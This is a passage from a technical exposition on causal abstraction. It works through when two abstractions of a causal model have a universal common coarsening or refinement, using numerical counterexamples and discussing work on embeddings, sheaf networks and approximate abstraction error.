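| Model with XW and Y | Model with X and WY |
|---|---|
| Do nothing: all eight states | Do nothing: all eight states |
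| Force XW: two states that differ only in Y | Force X: four states with the same X |
| Force Y: four states with the same Y | Force WY: two states that differ only in X |
| Force both: one state | Force both: one state |

Only the set of all eight states and the sets with one state occur in both columns. The universal model could therefore have only two kinds of intervention, doing nothing and forcing the entire state. But it also has to map to the model that keeps X and Y separate, where we can force X and leave Y alone. In that model, do(X=0) allows two states, (0, 0) and (0, 1), while doing nothing allows all four and forcing the entire state allows one. Neither matches do(X=0), so no universal common coarsening exists.

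Now suppose maps carry cluster assignments. In the route through XW and Y, the coarse X stands for the block {X, W}, and the coarse Y stands for Y alone. In the route through X and WY, the coarse X stands for X alone, and the coarse Y stands for {W, Y}. The routes assign W to different coarse variables, so the model that keeps X and Y separate is no longer a common coarsening. We cannot fix this by dropping W, because neither abstraction has a separate variable for it.

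Any common coarsening with cluster assignments must keep all three bits or none, for the same reason as in the previous example. If it keeps them, they form one block, and the coarse model has a single variable whose value is some function of (x, w, y). So the model with the single variable XWY maps to every common coarsening in exactly one way, which makes it the pushout. This holds even if maps may drop variables or merge values.

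The model that separates X from Y is a common coarsening under the first definition only because W has no effect on anything. If we force the coarse X to 0 through XW, we also have to choose a value for W. If we force it through X and WY, W stays random. Both interventions give the same predictions for X and Y, so a function on states cannot distinguish them, but they are different laboratory procedures. α-abstractions and maps between causal spaces preserve this difference, so the three bits have a pushout for them but not for τ-abstractions.

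## Why can combining two consistent partitions break interventional consistency?

Combining two sound abstractions can fail because of how they merge values, even when no cycle appears and the graph stays the same. We showed earlier that merges combine soundly when the merged values have the same effects. But a merge can also be justified for a second reason, and a merge justified for one reason can conflict with a merge justified for the other.

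### Two reasons for merging values

Consider a chain A → X → Y in which we merge some values of X and leave A and Y alone. Englberger and Dhami ask when the coarse variables still form a chain, so that A affects Y only by changing which cell X falls in. They describe two ways to choose the cells:

- Merging by effects puts values in one cell if they all give Y the same distribution. Definition 3.1 captures this kind of merge.
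- Merging by causes puts values in one cell if A can change the cell's total probability but not the proportions in which its values share it. Definition 3.4 captures this kind.

In a merge by causes, the cell is a sufficient statistic for A, meaning that once we know the cell, the exact value of X adds no information about A.

Definition 3.4 replaces the map τ from detailed values to cells with a random map ε, which picks a detailed value from a given cell. We can pick detailed values for a variable's parents and run the detailed mechanism, or run the coarse mechanism and then pick a detailed value for its output. The definition requires both procedures to give the same distribution, so ε must pick each value with its ordinary probability given the cell.

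Englberger and Dhami illustrate merging by causes with voters who see advertisements. Our version uses two voters and our own numbers. Without the advertisement, the first votes yes with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/4. The advertisement triples each voter's odds, raising these probabilities to 3/4 and 1/2. If exactly one of them votes yes, the probability that it is the first voter is 3/4, with or without the advertisement. The number of yes votes therefore captures everything the advertisement changes, even though the voters started with different leanings.

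Both conditions are stricter than the chain needs. To predict Y from A, we only need the average effect of each cell,

Σ P(y | x) P(x | cell, a), summed over the values x in the cell,

to be the same for every a. Merging by effects makes all the P(y | x) in a cell equal, and merging by causes keeps the weights fixed. The average could also stay the same by luck. Suppose a cell has three values that give Y = 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If A = 0 splits the cell's probability evenly between the first and last values, and A = 1 puts it all on the middle one, the average is 0.4 either way. Englberger and Dhami set such cases aside because they require the mechanisms for X and Y to be tuned to each other.

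### One merge of each kind

The following example is our own. A and Y are binary, and X has three values.

| | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after do(A=0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability after do(A=1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability that Y = 1, given this value of X | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One abstraction merges the values 1 and 2. This is a merge by causes, because the two values are equally likely whatever A is. The cell {1, 2} has probability 0.2 after do(A=0) and 0.8 after do(A=1), and it gives Y = 1 half of the time. The coarse chain therefore correctly predicts Y = 1 with probability 0.1 and 0.4, respectively.

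The other abstraction merges 2 with 3 by their effects, because neither value ever gives Y = 1. The value 1 stays separate and always gives Y = 1. Its probability is 0.1 or 0.4, so the predictions are again 0.1 and 0.4.

The finest common coarsening of the two partitions puts all three values of X in one cell. X is then constant and cannot transmit any effect of A, so the coarse chain predicts that A has no effect on Y. But switching A from 0 to 1 actually raises the probability of Y = 1 from 0.1 to 0.4.

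The value 2 can be merged with 1 because they respond in the same way to A, and with 3 because they have the same effect on Y. But 1 and 3 differ in both respects. The finest common coarsening still merges them, because it merges any values connected by a chain of merges, regardless of the reason for each one.

The problem almost disappears if all the links are merges by causes. Suppose the probabilities of 1 and 2 are always in one fixed ratio and those of 2 and 3 in another. Then the probabilities of 1 and 3 are in a fixed ratio too, and all three values can share a cell.

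Combining two consistent partitions can break consistency when a variable has a value that never occurs. Suppose X is 1 or 3 with equal probability after do(A=0), and is 1 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1 after do(A=1). Merging the unused value 2 with either 1 or 3 preserves consistency. Doing both also merges 1 with 3, which breaks consistency because their proportions depend on A. As far as X's causes are concerned, merges of its values combine soundly if every value has positive probability for at least one setting of A.

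### Causal partitions

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, define a natural partition of the causes and another of the effects. Their running example is a simulated experiment in which images cause activity in 100 neurons, and the aim is to discover which features of the images and of the activity matter. Two images belong to the same causal class if showing either one gives the same distribution of neural activity. Two patterns of activity belong to the same causal class if any given image is as likely to produce one as the other.

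In our chain, X is an effect of A and a cause of Y, so it has two causal partitions. Its partition as an effect has the cells {1, 2} and {3}, and its partition as a cause has the cells {1} and {2, 3}. These are the two partitions that conflicted. The conflict cannot arise in the systems that Chalupka and colleagues study, because each variable there is either the cause or the effect.

Chalupka and colleagues' rule for effects is stricter than Englberger and Dhami's because it requires equal probabilities instead of fixed proportions. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) after one manipulation and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) after another. The first two outcomes are in different causal classes, but they always make up one third and two thirds of their combined probability, so merging them loses no information about the manipulation. Chalupka and colleagues call their partition of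 the effects the minimal sufficient statistic among all partitions, but this example shows that this is true only if no two outcomes have probabilities in a constant ratio other than one.

### Can we repair the chain?

The failure leaves open whether the two abstractions of A → X → Y have some other best common coarsening, or pushout. If every coarse model must be a chain, maps may only merge values, and interventions may set A or Y but not X, then a pushout exists, but it retains only A. Every common coarsening has to merge all the values of X, so its Y cannot depend on A. This requires merging the two values of Y as well. Merging the values of A would not help, because do(A=0) and do(A=1) would then match the same coarse intervention while still giving Y different distributions. The pushout therefore carries no information about Y, even though both abstractions predict the effect of A on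 Y exactly.

We can do better by allowing a direct arrow from A to Y, which gives the merged model the arrows A → X, X → Y and A → Y. Its table for Y gives Y = 1 with probability 0.1 when A = 0 and 0.4 when A = 1. This model is consistent with every intervention on A and Y, and it is the pushout among models on this larger graph.

The new arrow implies that A would still affect Y if we held X fixed. But in the detailed model, all of A's influence on Y passes through X, so A makes no difference to Y if we set X by any method that ignores A. The coarse model still predicts 0.1 or 0.4, depending on A, after we set its X. No way of setting the detailed X reproduces this, so interventions on X must be excluded from the allowed interventions.

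In this example, we could delete X, since it has only one value left, and keep A → Y. That escape is not always available. Let X have a fourth value, with the following probabilities:

| | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 3 | X = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after do(A=0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Probability after do(A=1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability that Y = 1, given this value of X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

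The same two merges are sound here, and together they give the cells {1, 2, 3} and {4}. In {1, 2, 3}, Y = 1 has probability 0.2 when A = 0 and 0.4 when A = 1, while in {4}, Y is always 1. The coarse Y therefore depends on both X and A, so if we keep X, we need the direct arrow from A to Y. Deleting X would lose the difference between the cells.

Each added arrow also removes a prediction. The chain implies that A and Y are independent given X, which data could refute. An acyclic graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences. A framework that allows enough arrows can always represent the combined partition, but its graphs become less informative as arrows are added.

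### What does it mean to force a merged value?

We had to forbid interventions on X because forcing it into the cell {1, 2} could mean setting it to 1, which makes Y equal 1, or to 2, which makes Y equal 0. Spirtes and Scheines discuss the same problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, using total cholesterol as an example.

In their example, cholesterol has two components: HDL, which tends to prevent heart disease, and LDL, which tends to cause it. Each component is either high or low, independently of the other, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. The population shares below follow from the example's probabilities of high HDL (0.2) and high LDL (0.4).

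| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

About 61% of people with medium total cholesterol have heart disease. But a treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium could produce a risk of 10% or 80%, depending on which component it leaves high. The risk in the whole population is about 48%, so the treatment might lower or raise it.

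Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to describe the treatment's effect. We could report both possible risks, put a prior distribution on the ways of carrying out the treatment, or say that we can't tell. Reporting one risk as though it were the only possible one would be misleading. A randomised trial of a single drug would do this, because its results wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the heart.

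They also show that a manipulation can be ambiguous for one outcome and not for another. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 0.3 for both kinds of medium cholesterol, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. But a separate disease depends only on HDL, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect on that disease is still ambiguous. Whether a merge by effects is sound therefore depends on which outcomes the model includes.

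*Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) connects this to the standard assumption in medical and social statistics that a treatment has no hidden versions with different outcomes. For example, merging aspirin doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg into "took aspirin" is safe if each person would have the same outcome at every dose.

The answer also depends on what counts as a model. A Rubin causal model is a table of what would happen to each individual under various treatments, and it need not cover every treatment. Suppose that someone has X = 1 and Y = 1, and that forcing X to 2 would make Y equal 0. If we merge 1 with 2, then X is already in the merged cell and Y is 1, but forcing X into that cell makes Y equal 0. The result is a valid Rubin causal model, but it cannot be an SCM, because in an SCM forcing a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. If we add to the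 detailed table that forcing X to 1 leaves Y at 1, then merging no longer gives a Rubin causal model either, because the coarse table would need two different outcomes for the same treatment.

### Forcing a cell by lottery

One way to remove the ambiguity is to give each coarse intervention a probability distribution over the detailed interventions that could carry it out, as *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes. In our chain, the coarse intervention on {1, 2} could mean tossing a fair coin to set X to 1 or 2. Y would then equal 1 with probability 1/2, as the coarse model predicts. In Definition 3.4, ε uses the same fair-coin distribution.

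The choice of lottery becomes part of the model. Suppose two laboratories both set total cholesterol to medium, but one leaves LDL high half of the time and the other 90% of the time. The risks are then 45% and 73%. The laboratories use the same partition of states but allow different detailed interventions, so their models do not come from the same source model and don't form a span until we decide how to treat both lotteries.

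Choosing X's value at random does not make the combined chain consistent. If we set X to 1, 2 or 3 at random, independently of A, then Y has the same distribution whatever A is, whereas without this intervention Y's distribution depends on A. A chain in which X has only one value cannot reproduce both cases. We could let the random choice depend on A, but then X would still depend on A, as it does through the arrow from A to X, and we would no longer be forcing X.

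Interventions can be ambiguous even without merging. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, points out that in systems with feedback that have settled into equilibrium, different ways of enforcing the same value of a variable can have different effects. Mooij resolves this by specifying which equation an intervention replaces, as well as which variable it sets and to what value.

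### The abstract invariance condition

*Neural Causal Abstractions* defines a stricter version of merging by effects, called the abstract invariance condition. If the abstraction map sends two detailed states to the same coarse state, the detailed mechanisms must give outputs in the same coarse cells for both states under every fixed setting of the noise. Merging by effects requires only equal probabilities. Some coarse SCM reproduces all the counterfactuals of the detailed model exactly when that model, or another with the same counterfactuals, satisfies the condition.

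The paper also uses cholesterol as an example, with different numbers. HDL and LDL are each 0 or 1. Each copies a binary diet variable but independently flips 10% of the time. The risk of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, and 0.1 otherwise. The total, HDL + LDL, violates the condition because a total of 1 can correspond to either risk. The difference, LDL − HDL, satisfies it because it merges only the state where both are 0 with the state where both are 1, and the risk is 0.1 in both states.

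The total is still a sound merge by causes, because with either diet, 9% of people have only HDL equal to 1 and 9% have only LDL equal to 1. Someone who can change people's diets but can't set their cholesterol directly could use the total to make correct predictions. So the total and the difference are another pair of abstractions with one merge of each kind.

This time, combining the two partitions works. Their finest common coarsening has two cells, one where HDL and LDL are equal and one where they differ. The risk is 0.1 in the first cell and averages 0.5 in the second. With either diet, 18% of people are in the second cell, so the predicted risk is 0.82 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.172. This agrees with the detailed model, and it means diet has no overall effect on heart disease in this example. The combination works because the two kinds of merge stay in different cells, whereas in the earlier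 chain a single cell contained a link of each kind.

### Combining partitions by refinement

Two sound abstractions can also have an unsound coarsest common refinement, even though that refinement keeps every distinction that either abstraction makes.

Let C be a binary variable and U a hidden fair coin. Let Y₁ = U and Y₂ = U xor C, where xor gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. One abstraction keeps Y₁, the other keeps Y₂, and both ignore C by merging its values. Both are sound because Y₁ and Y₂ are each a fair coin whatever the value of C.

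The coarsest common refinement of the two partitions keeps both Y₁ and Y₂ but still ignores C. After do(C=0) the two outcomes always agree, and after do(C=1) they always disagree. Since both interventions correspond to the same coarse intervention, no single joint distribution of Y₁ and Y₂ is right for both. To restore consistency, we have to separate the values of C again, which gives us the original detailed model.

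The hidden coin makes this possible by linking the outcomes. If C were the only parent of Y₁ and Y₂ and their noise terms were independent, their separate distributions would determine their joint distribution. A model that ignored C would then be sound for the pair whenever it was sound for each outcome separately.

We can also remove the hidden coin and treat (Y₁, Y₂) as a single variable Y with four values. The graph is then C → Y, and both abstractions only merge values by effects. Such merges always have a sound common coarsening, but here their common refinement is unsound. For groupings of variables on an acyclic graph, by contrast, common refinements were always admissible, but common coarsenings could fail.

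A similar problem arises when we merge values based on their causes. Let A₁ and A₂ be independent fair coins, and let X = A₁ xor A₂. If we keep only one coin, we may merge the two values of X, because they are equally likely whatever that coin's value is. The common refinement keeps both coins and still merges the values of X, but these are no longer equally likely, because the two coins together determine X.

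Chalupka and colleagues say that two coarse causal relations can be combined if they are non-interacting, meaning that the joint probability of their effects is the product of the separate probabilities. In their simulation, a horizontal bar in the image produces a pulse of neural activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar produces a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. These two relations are non-interacting, so an image with both bars produces both the pulse and the rhythm with probability 0.64.

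This condition rules out the xor example, where independence would give each combination of Y₁ and Y₂ probability 1/4. But it is stricter than necessary. If Y₁ and Y₂ both equal U and C affects neither, ignoring C is sound for the pair, even though the outcomes are perfectly correlated.

The abstract invariance condition also rules out the xor example before we combine anything. If U = 0, Y₂ equals C, so the abstraction that keeps Y₂ and ignores C violates the condition. If two value partitions on the same variables satisfy the condition, so do their finest common coarsening and their coarsest common refinement. The refinement does because two states that share a cell in both partitions lead to outputs that share a cell in both. For the coarsening, the earlier proof for merges by effects still works with the noise held fixed.

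The condition that gives this stability also rejects some abstractions that make correct predictions for every intervention they allow: the merge of 1 with 2 in our chain, the use of total cholesterol to study diets, and the model that keeps Y₂ and ignores C.

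## What do the existing theorems on gluing causal models establish?

Several theorems show how to combine causal models, some of them using pushouts. In most, the combined model is larger or more detailed than the originals, whereas a universal common coarsening is less detailed than either of the two models it coarsens. The constructions differ in what the two models share and in the direction of the maps. An injective map sends different things to different things, so it places one model inside another. Most abstractions are instead surjective, meaning that they reach everything in their target.

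| What the two models share | Maps | Universal construction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part | From the part into each model, injective | Pushout | A larger model that contains both |
| An abstraction | From each model to the abstraction, surjective | Pullback | A more detailed model that abstracts to both |
| A larger model that contains them | From each model into the larger one, injective | Pullback | Their overlap |
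| A detailed model that they coarsen | From the detailed model to each, surjective | Pushout | A universal common coarsening |

In *One Model to Rule Them All*, Englberger and Dhami (2026) define two categories of causal Bayesian networks whose maps commute with interventions. The maps are injective and represent submodels in one category, and are surjective and represent abstractions in the other. They prove that models sharing a subsystem merge by a pushout in the category of submodels, and that models sharing an abstraction merge by a pullback in the category of abstractions. Neither result concerns a pushout of abstractions.

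Englberger and Dhami give sufficient conditions for both constructions to exist. Some are topological, meaning they concern the graph, and others concern the variables' domains (their sets of values). The next two subsections use our own small examples to show why both constructions need conditions.

### Models that share a part

In our example, a submodel is a set of variables that contains all the parents of its members, with the same probability tables as in the full model. No arrow enters a submodel from outside, so forcing an outside variable cannot affect it.

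Let A be a fair coin. One model has the graph A → B, where B equals A with probability 0.9. The other has the graph A → C, where C equals A with probability 0.8. Gluing them along A gives the graph B ← A → C with the same conditional probabilities. In the glued model, B and C agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which can't be calculated from either original model alone.

The glued model is the pushout. Any other model that contains both originals, with A in the same place, must have variables with the tables of B and C, and these are two different variables because their tables differ. That model therefore also contains the glued model, in exactly one compatible way.

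Gluing submodels of this kind never creates a cycle. No arrow enters the shared part from outside, and no arrow runs between the unshared parts, so any cycle would already lie in one of the original models.

The pushout no longer exists if we change one number so that C also equals A with probability 0.9. The model A → B then contains both originals, since we can send B and C to the same variable. The glued model has no compatible map to A → B, because B and C would have to agree always instead of 82% of the time. A → B can't be the pushout either, because B and C are separate in the glued model. A pushout would have to map to both models, so B and C would have to be both the same variable and different variables. We can avoid the problem by giving the variables names that every map must preserve, as people do in practice when they know that B is rainfall and C is traffic.

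We also relied on each submodel containing all the parents of its variables. Without that requirement, a larger model could give B and C another common cause while both original models remained correct about the variables they cover. The glued model would then be wrong about B and C jointly, so it could not be universal. The xor example in the previous section works this way, since each outcome alone is a fair coin but the two are not independent.

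*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) merges models under a looser requirement on parents. A variable's parents in one expert's model may be more distant ancestors in the combined model, as long as they still screen it off from that expert's other variables, meaning that those variables make no difference to it once the parents are fixed. The main theorem is that, for matching settings of the outside variables, the combined model agrees with each expert's model on the effects of forcing that expert's variables. The proof is by induction on depth, the length of the longest path from an outside variable. The theorem does not compare the combined model with other models that also agree with the experts' models in this way, so it does not establish a universal property.

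### Models that share an abstraction

A pullback of abstractions is a common refinement through which every other common refinement factors. Two fair coins show that it may not exist.

Let X and Y be fair coins in separate models, and let their shared abstraction be the model with one state. We can refine both models in at least two ways:

- One fair coin W, which X and Y both copy.
- A pair of independent fair coins, where X copies one and Y copies the other.

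Suppose a pullback exists. Each of its states gives a value for X and a value for Y, and these values agree with some probability r. A compatible map from any other common refinement to the pullback preserves both the values of X and Y and the probabilities. So in every common refinement, X and Y must agree with probability r. But they agree with probability 1 in the first refinement and 1/2 in the second, so there is no pullback.

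Considering interventions does not rule out this case. We can treat each refinement as a model with a single variable that has two values in the first case and four in the second. Intervening on that variable sets both X and Y as expected, so every abstraction here is consistent. Any correct set of conditions for the existence of pullbacks has to exclude this case.

The pullback can fail to exist when both models split the same variable, because nothing specifies how the two splits are related. Suppose, as in our earlier result about merging values, that all the models have the same acyclic graph with no hidden common causes, and that the maps only merge values that have the same effects. Then the pullback exists if the two models never split the same variable.

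A drug trial illustrates the construction. The shared abstraction records whether a patient was treated, which happens half of the time, and whether the patient recovered. The probability of recovery is 0.3 without treatment and 0.8 with it. One model splits treatment into a low dose, with probability 0.2, and a high dose, with probability 0.3, each of which gives the same 0.8 chance of recovery. The other model leaves treatment alone but splits recovery into slow and fast. The pullback records both dose and speed:

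| | No recovery | Slow recovery | Fast recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Low dose | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| High dose | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The rows for the two doses are equal because the second model has only one row for treated patients. If that model is an exact abstraction of some more detailed model, every form of treatment in the detailed model must give the same distribution over recovery speeds. A trial in which the high dose led to faster recovery would refute the pullback, but it would also show that the second model is not an exact abstraction of the real system.

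The general proof repeats the same step for each variable. The model that splits a variable keeps all of its detail, so consistency with that model determines the variable's table in any common refinement. The pullback uses these tables, and every other common refinement maps to it by one function per variable.

Pullbacks of abstractions may not exist, although pushouts on the same kind of fixed graph always exist. We found the reverse for groupings of variables, so we can infer little about one construction from a theorem about the other.

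### Embedding several models in a coarser one

Causal embeddings come closer to a common coarsening because they remove detail. Schooltink and Zennaro (*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, 2026) define an embedding as a map that coarsens a detailed model and places the result inside a larger system. An embedding is an α-abstraction that need not reach every coarse variable.

In their example, one model covers human hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. Both embed in a coarser ecosystem model whose variables are humans, predators, deer and squirrels. The second embedding sums wolves and eagles to get predators, and sums red deer and fallow deer to get deer. The ecosystem model is not an abstraction of either detailed model, because the first has no variable for predators and the second has none for humans.

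An embedding must also respect the graphs. Two coarse variables must have a directed path between them that passes only through variables the embedding doesn't use exactly when some of their detailed counterparts have such a path. The same rule applies to common causes that the embedding doesn't use. Schooltink and Zennaro prove that whenever a map of variables satisfies these graphical conditions, we can choose mechanisms for the coarse model that make the embedding interventionally consistent.

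That theorem covers one embedding at a time. Two embeddings may constrain the same coarse model in incompatible ways, for instance if the two detailed models predict different numbers of squirrels. Schooltink and Zennaro define the multi-resolution causal marginal problem as finding a coarse model that satisfies all the embeddings. It generalises the problem in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, where Gresele et al. look for all joint SCMs that are counterfactually consistent with several SCMs with overlapping sets of variables. They show that the overlaps narrow the range of possible models, so adding variables can rule out a model that more data on the original variables would not.

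In both problems, the answer is a set of models, which may contain many members or none. The multi-resolution version also takes the coarse variables and the maps to them as input, whereas constructing a universal common coarsening would require determining the coarse variables.

Schooltink and Zennaro show by example that the coarse model may not be unique. One model covers binary variables X and Y, another covers Y and Z, and a third has to contain both. They choose probabilities under which X = 1 in 60% of all cases. In their appendix, they average P(Z | X, Y) over X with the weights P(X), but the correct weights for keeping the joint distribution of Y and Z fixed are P(X | Y). The example still works with this correction. Their probabilities make X = 1 in 75% of the cases where Y = 1. If we suppose that Z = 1 in 60% of those cases, then two of the possible joint models are:

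| | Z = 1 given X = 0, Y = 1 | Z = 1 given X = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 1 after seeing Y = 1 | Z = 1 after do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint model | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Another | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Observations of Y and Z cannot distinguish these models, but an experiment on Y can.

Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the joint distributions are unique if at least one embedding constrains each causal arrow and each hidden common cause. This turns out not to be enough, even when the embeddings are interventionally consistent. Let X and Y be independent fair coins that both have arrows to Z. One model covers X and Z, and the other covers Y and Z, so each arrow appears in one of them. Here are two different tables for the probability that Z = 1:

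| | X = 0, Y = 0 | X = 0, Y = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Another | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

In both tables, Z = 1 has probability 0.4 when we force X to 0 and 0.6 when we force X to 1, and the same is true for Y. Forcing Z affects neither coin. The two smaller models are therefore consistent with either table.

If we know the graph and it has no hidden common causes, a stronger condition is sufficient, namely that each variable appears with all its parents in at least one of the smaller models. That model then determines the variable's conditional probability table, and the tables together determine the whole joint model.

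Schooltink and Zennaro also use embeddings to merge data. In a simulation of the ecosystem, they estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels from 2,000 samples of one model and 4,000 of the other. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The error was about 0.34 and 0.77 for the separate datasets and 0.22 for the merged one. The merged data can also be used to estimate how predators and humans vary together, although neither dataset contains both. But this requires filling in missing values. The two datasets do not in general determine those values, and when they don't, the estimate depends partly on the assumptions of the method that fills them in.

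### Networks of abstractions

Sheaf theory studies when local pieces of information fit together into a whole. For example, if two functions agree wherever they are both defined, exactly one function on their combined domain extends them both. *Universal Causal Inference in a Topos* (Mahadevan, 2025) uses this idea to combine the local functions of a causal model into one global function. Gluing works less well for probability distributions, as the example of the two coins showed.

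D'Acunto and Battiloro, in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, instead apply sheaves to networks of causal models, treating each SCM as an imperfect, subjective representation. D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, develop a version in which each agent in a network has its own model and the edges represent abstractions between agents. They argue that it makes no sense to ask for a single true model behind all the agents. In our main question, by contrast, both abstractions start from the same detailed model.

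Their models produce mixtures of Gaussian distributions, and their abstractions are linear and group variables into disjoint blocks. In one application, five trading agents view the same market through finer or coarser groupings of industries.

A global section assigns a distribution to every agent so that the distributions agree exactly along every edge. D'Acunto and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for a consistent network to have global sections. The conditions involve the connection Laplacian, a matrix that measures disagreement across the network. They also give conditions under which agents who repeatedly adjust to their neighbours converge to a global section.

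A simplified example of ours, with numbers instead of distributions, shows how such a matrix detects agreement. Three agents hold the numbers a, b and c. The edges require a = b, b = c and c = −a. The total disagreement is

(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c + a)².

The kernel of this expression's matrix consists of all the assignments with no disagreement. Going around the loop gives a = −a, so the kernel contains only a = b = c = 0. If the last edge instead required c = a, the kernel would contain every assignment with a = b = c. Non-zero numbers can satisfy any two of the original edges, but not all three.

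When two agents work at different levels of detail, D'Acunto and colleagues compare them at the finer level. Each abstraction is a matrix, and its transpose takes the coarser agent's information back to the finer level. For example, suppose the finer agent has variables x₁ and x₂, and the coarser agent has y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The transpose sends y to (y/√2, y/√2), so perfect agreement requires x₁ = x₂. The finer agent's distribution then contains no variation that the coarser agent lacks. An ordinary abstraction, by contrast, allows x₁ and x₂ to differ and discards the difference.

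In sheaf theory, the collection of all global sections has a universal property because it is a limit, as pullbacks are. But a global section assigns distributions to models already in the network. It does not produce a new model that all the agents' models abstract to.

### Products of causal spaces

Buchholz and colleagues combine two causal spaces into a product, whose states are pairs with one state from each space. Probabilities multiply, both with and without interventions, so intervening on a component of one space has no effect on the other. Each space also has an inclusion map into the product, which keeps that space's state and draws the other's at random.

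This product lacks the universal property that "product" usually implies in category theory. A fair coin W maps to each of two fair coins by copying its outcome. A compatible map from W to their product would have to send heads to (heads, heads) and tails to (tails, tails), so the two coins would always match. In the product they match only half of the time, so no such map exists.

The inclusions don't make the product universal either. Each of the two coins also maps to W by copying. A compatible map from the product to W would have to return both the first coin's value and the second coin's value, which is impossible when the coins differ.

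We also have to restrict the maps before looking for universal properties among causal spaces, because an inclusion followed by an abstraction may not be a valid map. Buchholz and colleagues give an example in which X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables and Y is their sum plus standard normal noise. We can include the model of X₁ and Y in the full model, and we can abstract the full model to X₁ + X₂ and Y. To compose these maps, we have to guess X₂ from X₁ and Y, which gives X₁ + X₂ an average of (X₁ + Y)/2. X₁ + X₂ should depend only on X₁, but it now also depends on Y. This problem does not arise if the first map is an abstraction.

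Their most relevant result for common coarsenings is a lemma about perfect abstractions. A perfect abstraction consists of a surjective function on states and a surjective cluster assignment. The lemma establishes that at most one causal space can be the target for a given choice of these two functions. A target exists if the effects of forcing detailed components depend only on the coarse values we force them to.

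The lemma leads to a positive answer for finite causal spaces, although Buchholz and colleagues do not use it this way. Given two perfect abstractions of one causal space, we can combine their cluster assignments by uniting overlapping blocks, and their partitions of states by following chains of merges. A chain can change one united block at a time while leaving the others fixed, so each united block gets its own set of coarse values.

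When we force some of the united blocks, any two settings that the first abstraction merges have the same effects on its coarse states, and therefore on the combined ones. The same holds for the second abstraction. The effects are then the same along every chain of such merges, so they depend only on the combined coarse values, and the lemma gives exactly one causal space as the target. Any other common coarsening by perfect abstractions factors through this space in exactly one way, because its functions on states and components do.

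This extends our earlier result about grouping the components of a causal space by letting the abstractions merge values too. However, perfect abstractions must be consistent when we force any block, so they exclude merges by causes. As before, the resulting causal space may not correspond to any acyclic model.

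## Does a common coarsening survive when the abstractions are only approximate?

So far, an abstraction has had to match the detailed model's predictions exactly, but few abstractions in science do. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of El Niño, which Chalupka and colleagues recovered by coarsening detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific. Their coarse model was informative, but its predictions only approximated the actual outcomes.

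The finest common coarsening of two approximate abstractions can be badly wrong, however small their errors are. The examples and proofs in this section are our own unless we name a source.

### How wrong is an abstraction?

For each allowed intervention i, the consistency square compares two distributions on the coarse states. The abstraction error is the largest distance between them:

error(τ, ω) = max over i of d(Q[ω(i)], τ(P[i])).

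A simple choice for the distance d is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a binary outcome, this is the absolute difference between their probabilities of a 1.

For the bad lamp variable D from the first section, do(D=0) can mean forcing both switches off, in which case the lamp lights 10% of the time, or forcing both on, in which case it lights 90% of the time. A coarse model's best prediction is 50%, so its error is 0.4 in either case.

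Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, instead carry out each coarse intervention by a lottery, as we did earlier for merged values. If the lottery for do(D=0) is equally likely to turn both switches off or both on, the lamp lights half the time and the error drops from 0.4 to 0. They want the error to depend on the lottery, but a small error then guarantees nothing about other ways of carrying out the intervention, so we keep the stricter definition for our examples.

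### Errors along a chain of abstractions

Modellers often simplify in stages, from M to M′ and then from M′ to M″. Rischel and Weichwald argue that the error of the whole simplification should be at most the sum of the errors of its steps. Otherwise, we could check each new model against the previous one and still know little about its error relative to the original.

Whether this holds depends on the distance. Consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section,

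D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

Rischel and Weichwald use an example to show that it fails. Two air conditioners each have settings from 1 to 100, and the room temperature T also ranges from 1 to 100. When both are set to 100, the probability that T = n is proportional to 1/n². When only the first is set to 100, it is proportional to 1/n³, and otherwise to 1/100ⁿ. M′ ignores the second air conditioner's effect on T, and M″ ignores the effects of both. The table compares their predictions for T when we force both settings to 100.

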